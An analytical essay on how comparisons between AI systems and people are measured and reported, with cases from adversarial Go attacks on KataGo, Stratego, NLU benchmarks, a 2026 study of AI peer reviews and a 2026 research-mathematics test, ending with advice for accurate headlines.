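The most striking failure of this kind is in Go, where programs have beaten the best people since 2016. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program by having it play against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

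The attacker wins by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by being good at Go in the normal sense. In the best-known attack, it gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the threat until it is too late to save the stones. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. People could learn it too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the paper, used it to beat superhuman programs without help from a computer.

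KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training, which made the ring attack less reliable but did not remove the weakness. In tests reported in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new version of the attack won 65% of games against the KataGo of December 2023. The developer then added positions from that version too, but another version won 56% against the KataGo of May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 possible continuations per move.

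Ordinary games were very unlikely to reveal this weakness, because a sensible player wouldn't try such a plan. If a weakness shows up in one ordinary game in 1,000, a 100-game match has about a 10% chance of exposing it, and it would take about 3,000 games to have a 95% chance. An opponent looking for weaknesses can find one much sooner.

KataGo still beats the best professionals when they play normal Go, and the attackers had an advantage that no human champion would grant, since they could practise endlessly against an opponent that didn't learn from its losses. The attacks therefore don't show that KataGo was never superhuman, but they do refute the stronger claim that no person can beat it. This kind of weakness may not matter much in a program that only plays Go, but it would matter a great deal in a system that guards a bank's network, because attackers will look for it.

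### Twenty games of Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece, so good players bluff a lot and sometimes lose to weaker ones. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, tested their program Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent over 600 weeks as the top-ranked player.

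They chose a 20-game series to reduce the effect of luck and to give Niemeijer time to find the program's weaknesses. They spread the games over three weeks so he could rest and prepare between them, and told him the program would not adapt to him. He received $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four, a score of 85% with draws counted as half. With draws excluded, a player evenly matched with its opponent would win at least 15 of 16 games in about one series in 3,900, and the exact 95% interval for Ataraxos's win rate is 70% to almost 100%. Sokota and colleagues rightly caution that the games were not independent, because Niemeijer could change his play from one to the next. But only he had that chance to adapt, which makes Ataraxos's result more convincing.

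Beating one opponent, however good, doesn't show that a program can beat others. At the 2025 world championship, attendees played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two. For Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, the researchers arranged four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, and their program won all four series.

The opponents matter as much as the score. DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program, won 42 of 50 online games against people in 2022, according to The Decoder, which described the opponents as professionals. That 84% is almost the same as Ataraxos's score against Niemeijer, yet Sokota and colleagues write that DeepNash did not reach the level of top humans.

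### When a few games are enough

A short match can settle which of two opponents is stronger if the gap between them is wide and luck plays little part. A system that wins 99% of its games has a 94% chance of winning six in a row, while one with a 100-point Elo lead has only a 7% chance. A 6–0 win therefore suggests a large lead, provided the organisers didn't select those games from a longer record.

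The same six games would be almost no evidence in poker, where a beginner can win six hands in a row against a champion. In Stratego, Sokota and colleagues consider Elo ratings "useful but flawed", because bluffing and random choices can shrink the gap between a strong player and a weaker one. The more a game depends on luck, the larger the difference in skill must be for a short match to reveal it.

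Earlier results can also make up for a short match. AlphaGo's 3–0 win over Ke Jie on its own gives an interval of 29% to 100% for its win rate, but a version of the program had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals a few months before. Curly's developers had no such record to add to their four matches, and the robot's earlier version had lost to a high school team.

A short match is least useful for a claim that a system beats everyone. After sixty wins without a loss, the system's true loss rate against the same kind of opponent could still be as high as about 6%. It could be much higher against someone who has studied the system for a month.

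## Reporting the comparison: from the paper to the headline

A 75% win rate proves little if it comes from only four matches, but readers can't know that unless someone tells them the number of matches. STREAM, a standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, lists what a company should disclose about its human baseline and about whoever graded the answers. For each item, it sets a minimum requirement and a stricter one that earns full credit.

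| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People in the baseline | Their number and qualifications, including the field of any "experts" | How the company recruited them, and any likely bias in the sample |
| Human scores | A suitable summary, such as the average | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any differences from the AI's test |
| Human graders | Their qualifications, their instructions, whether they knew who wrote each answer, and whether they largely agreed | Their number and recruitment, how they settled disagreements, and a measure of agreement |
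| AI grader | Which model it was, and whether anyone checked it against people or another model | Any changes to the model, a sample of its instructions, and the results of the check |

Most of the reasons apply to any comparison with people. A small sample gives a noisy baseline, and without a measure of uncertainty nobody can tell a real difference from chance. "Expert" can describe someone whose knowledge is irrelevant to the test, such as a plant biologist answering questions about viruses. Recruitment matters because 15 people from one laboratory probably know the same things. McCaslin and colleagues also want all these details in the company's own report, even if another organisation tested the people, so that readers don't have to search for them.

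Such a description can be short. McCaslin and colleagues wrote an example for an imaginary company. In two short paragraphs, it describes 15 experts with PhDs, gives the number of specialists in each field and their years of experience (4 to 28), explains how the company found them, and states that 13 were based in the United States.

The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company can meet every requirement with a bad baseline, such as three tired students, as long as it describes that baseline honestly. The first version is also limited to chemistry and biology benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to fields such as cybersecurity. When details would be dangerous to publish, they suggest that the company show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement.

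### "Superhuman" scores in language understanding

Many early claims about language models would have failed these requirements. By 2023, AI systems had overtaken the human baselines on several popular tests of reading and reasoning, and some researchers considered the tasks solved. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined where those baselines came from. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tasks, the best systems beat the human score on six, and people ranked eighth overall.

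On almost every task, people answered far fewer questions than the systems did. The human score of 89% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, came from 100 questions, about 3% of the number the systems answered. The Wilson interval for 89 out of 100 runs from 81% to 94%. That range includes 92.4%, the best score among the five leading systems, so the systems may have been no better than people.

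Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and one task had no reported pay. Workers on $3.60 an hour had little reason to read carefully. Some official answers were also wrong. One passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the answer key says that washing your hair with it is bad. A careful person loses a point on that question, while a system trained on similar questions may have learned patterns that lead to the official answer.

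Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was "no real evidence" of superhuman performance by language models, and that nobody could claim the opposite either. That conclusion is now out of date. The leading systems on those tests had been trained for each task, and ChatGPT did worse than them and the human baselines. Since then, general-purpose models have outscored licensed accountants and championship debaters who did the same tasks.

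Their advice on reporting has held up better. They asked researchers to state how many people took part, where they came from, how they were trained and what they earned per hour, and to publish each person's answers. With those answers, anyone can recalculate the baseline as an average, a best score or a pooled score. Many researchers still leave out much more basic details, such as how long people had for the test.

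### How a claim grows on its way to the reader

Most people never see the paper, only an article whose writer may have worked mainly from a press release. At each step, someone can replace a precise description with a grander one. In a 2014 *BMJ* study, Petroc Sumner and colleagues measured this for health research by comparing 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories.

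| Exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than in the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A claim about people based on research on animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The last row is closest to a mislabelled human baseline, because in both cases a result from one population becomes a claim about another. Journalists seldom made this mistake when the press release had avoided it. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A scientist who oversells a result to the press office may oversell it to reporters too. Still, universities and companies have good reason to check their own announcements before they blame journalists. In the curling case, a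 research institute's own announcement overstated the opponents' level by calling them "top-level athletes".

In 2022 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a list of 18 pitfalls for journalists to avoid when covering AI. The pitfalls include careless comparisons with human skills, promotional terms copied from companies, and performance figures reported without uncertainty or caveats.

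### The Harvard study of paper reviews

An October 2026 study had an unusually strong human baseline, but some headlines still inflated it. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 124 draft papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard University service that comments on academics' papers before they submit them to a journal.

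Specialists in each paper's field chose the reviewers, who worked at different institutions from the authors. The service paid them well, told them good work was likely to lead to more work, and asked them to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated their review's quality as high or very high. Ten papers had two human reviews, bringing the total to 134 reviews.

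Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper under two conditions. In one, it had the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and in the other, it had instructions written for an AI and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged which review of each paper was better. King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company because AI graders can favour models from their own family.

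GPT-5.5 judged each pair of reviews twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. This keeps a preference for whichever review comes first from affecting the result. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the AI review won 132 pairs, and in the other two the judge's choice changed with the order. "All 132 decided comparisons" and "132 of 134 comparisons" are therefore both correct, but the second gives readers the total. EconoTimes also noticed that a figure in the paper appears to show 134 wins out of 134, a discrepancy the paper does not explain.

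Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten pairs each and preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. Turner (2026) points out in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors did not know one review in each pair came from an AI. The exact 95% interval for their preference rate is 69% to 96%. The real uncertainty is greater because only three people made the 30 judgements, which may have covered as few as ten papers.

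The editors had not read the papers, and neither had GPT-5.5 in the main comparison, so confident but mistaken criticisms could have swayed their choices. Two further checks suggest that this does not explain the result. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that GPT-5.5 still chose the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs when given the full paper. King and Worthington checked individual claims against the papers and counted 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of the AI's claims (5%) and 152 in 956 assessments of the human reviewers' claims (16%).

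*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects other objections. Critics found that nearly all the papers were quantitative, which is a good reason not to extend the result to history or philosophy. They also found that an AI had generated the aspects on which the AI judge compared the reviews, but this affects the comparisons on particular aspects, such as methods or framing, more than the overall verdicts. Critics added that the editors may not have known the papers' fields, which is another reason to be careful with the editors' 26 out of 30. King directs the institute that developed rapidPeer, but a finding that software outperforms rapidPeer's paid reviewers does little to promote the service.

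The abstract accurately calls the reviewers "well-compensated human experts". In the title, "at their best" describes their reviews, which they wrote under very good conditions. EconoTimes kept to "experts" in its headline, but some other headlines turned "at their best" into a claim about the reviewers themselves. Dolan's headline has "top human experts", although the article below it calls them well-paid. The Chinese news portal 新浪网 ran the headline *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), which says that Harvard sent out its "strongest experts", but the people who reviewed Harvard's papers worked elsewhere. A specialist whom others in the field recommend may be excellent without being near the top of it.

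"Peer review" is also slightly misleading. Journal reviewers help an editor decide what to publish, but rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. The study compared the feedback given to authors, so Turner is right to leave publication decisions out of the conclusion.

For a journal considering AI reviews, the baseline was stronger than necessary. Turner cites the psychologist Paul Bloom, who argues that the relevant comparison is with the tired, unpaid median reviewer. An AI that beats well-paid reviewers presumably also beats most unpaid ones, but that depends on the model. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which the journal's human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Readers can't tell from a headline about "AI" that results differ between models.

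### Who stood for humans in the "hardest maths test"

Headlines can also report a human win that never took place. In June 2026, *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (Husain, 2026) reported in Gulf News on First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics. The headline of a Chinese report that draws on *Nature*, *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), also declared AI inferior to humans.

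No human took the test. As 王 explains, ten researchers from different fields each supplied a problem that they had already solved but not published. Only solved problems could be included, so people had a pooled score of ten out of ten before the test began, with each point earned by a different person. One mathematician facing all ten problems, most of them outside her own field, might have solved fewer than the best AI system did. Husain nevertheless writes that no model matched "the standard of a top human mathematician".

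The AI side was incomplete too. Only four systems took part, one from OpenAI and three from universities, and Google's specialised mathematics system, Aletheia, was absent. The best, from ETH Zurich, solved six of the ten problems by 王's count. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, puts the best score at six or seven. Howlett's headline is better than Husain's because its grade is based on the share of problems solved and it doesn't imply a human opponent when there was none.

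The claim that humans were winning soon looked dated. Adamczewski and Bloom record that in July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the results fully solve 63% of the problems and solve special cases of another 27%.

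Eight days later, First Proof (2026) announced the results of a test with ten new problems. The best system solved nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Both scores were two higher than the same team or company had achieved in the previous round. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) specifies that each system had one attempt per question. Leaving aside faults in writing and citation, the five systems together solved all ten problems, though none did so alone, so AI now also had ten out of ten by the pooled standard that had been used for people.

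OpenAI's 372 problems could mislead readers in the opposite direction. Nobody had solved them before, so people score zero on them, compared with ten out of ten on First Proof's problems. Both scores result purely from how the organisers chose the questions, so neither is a human baseline. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and had some success with about 9% of them. To find out how mathematicians compare, researchers would need to give them a random selection of the 4,000 and a similar budget.

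### Ten questions and a model sentence

The following questions cover what a reader needs to know about any comparison between AI and people. If researchers answer them in the paper's summary, a press office will have to guess much less.

| Question | Harvard reviews | June mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who were the people, and how many took part? | Paid outside specialists, who wrote 134 reviews | Ten researchers |
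| 2. How did the organisers find them? | Specialists in each field picked them | Each supplied a problem |
| 3. What is the label based on? | The specialists' choice and good ratings from authors | Having solved one problem |
| 4. Did both sides do the same task? | Yes, they reviewed the same papers | No, each person had solved one problem and each system tried ten |
| 5. Which conditions favoured one side? | Only people could see supplementary files, and the AI could search the web in one version | People chose problems they had already solved |
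| 6. How did the researchers combine the results? | Share of pairs that the AI review won | Number of problems solved |
| 7. How many results were there, including failures and draws? | 134 pairs, two of them undecided | Ten problems for each system |
| 8. Who judged, and did they know which side was which? | GPT-5.5 and three former editors, without labels | Experts, who had only AI answers to grade |
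| 9. Which system was it, when, and with how much human help? | Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, working alone | Four systems in June 2026, working alone |
| 10. Who gains from the result? | The researchers' institute runs the review service | Mathematicians set and graded the test |

Asking the third question would reveal discrepancies like Mercor's description of its accountants as "junior" in one heading and "CPAs" in the page's title. The question about human help reflects a complaint that Adamczewski and Bloom attribute to the mathematician Terence Tao, that reports of AI solving open problems often leave out how much mathematicians guided the system, the number of attempts, and the cost.

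The most important answers fit into one sentence:

*In [month and year], [system and version] scored [result] against [number of people, with their qualification or their ranking and its date] at [task], under [conditions], over [number of trials].*

Written this way, the result against one of the table tennis robot's opponents would read: "Between February and April 2026, Sony's robot Ace won all three of its externally umpired, best-of-three singles matches against Miyuu Kihara, who was 26th in the women's world rankings that April."

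Dolan's headline and Husain's would become:

- "In 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 124 draft papers that paid specialists had reviewed between 2019 and 2026. An AI judge preferred Claude's review in 132 of 134 comparisons, and three former journal editors did so in 26 of 30."
- "In June 2026 the best of four AI systems solved six or seven of ten unpublished research problems in mathematics, each of which a different mathematician had already solved."

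### Fitting the comparison into a headline

These sentences are too long for a headline. They belong in the first or second paragraph of the article, and the headline only has to avoid contradicting them. A headline that does so is rarely longer than an inflated one, because inflated labels also take up space.

| Published headline | Accurate headline |
|---|---|
| "AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons", followed by the source (14 words in all) | "Former editors and AI judge prefer AI feedback on drafts to paid experts'" (13 words) |
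| "AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won" (11 words) | "AI solves at most seven of ten unpublished maths problems" (10 words) |

In a trial published in 2019, Rachel Adams, Sumner and colleagues edited a random selection of health press releases so that their claims matched the evidence. They found no sign that the edited releases got less news coverage. An editor might still object that the accurate versions are duller and will attract fewer readers. The trial measured whether journalists picked up a story, but didn't measure how many people clicked on it.

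Sometimes the missing condition is so important that no headline should name a winner without it. For NooK, the headline could be "Bridge program outplays world champions as declarer." It is only seven words long, and even readers who don't know what a declarer is can tell that the program did not win at the whole game.
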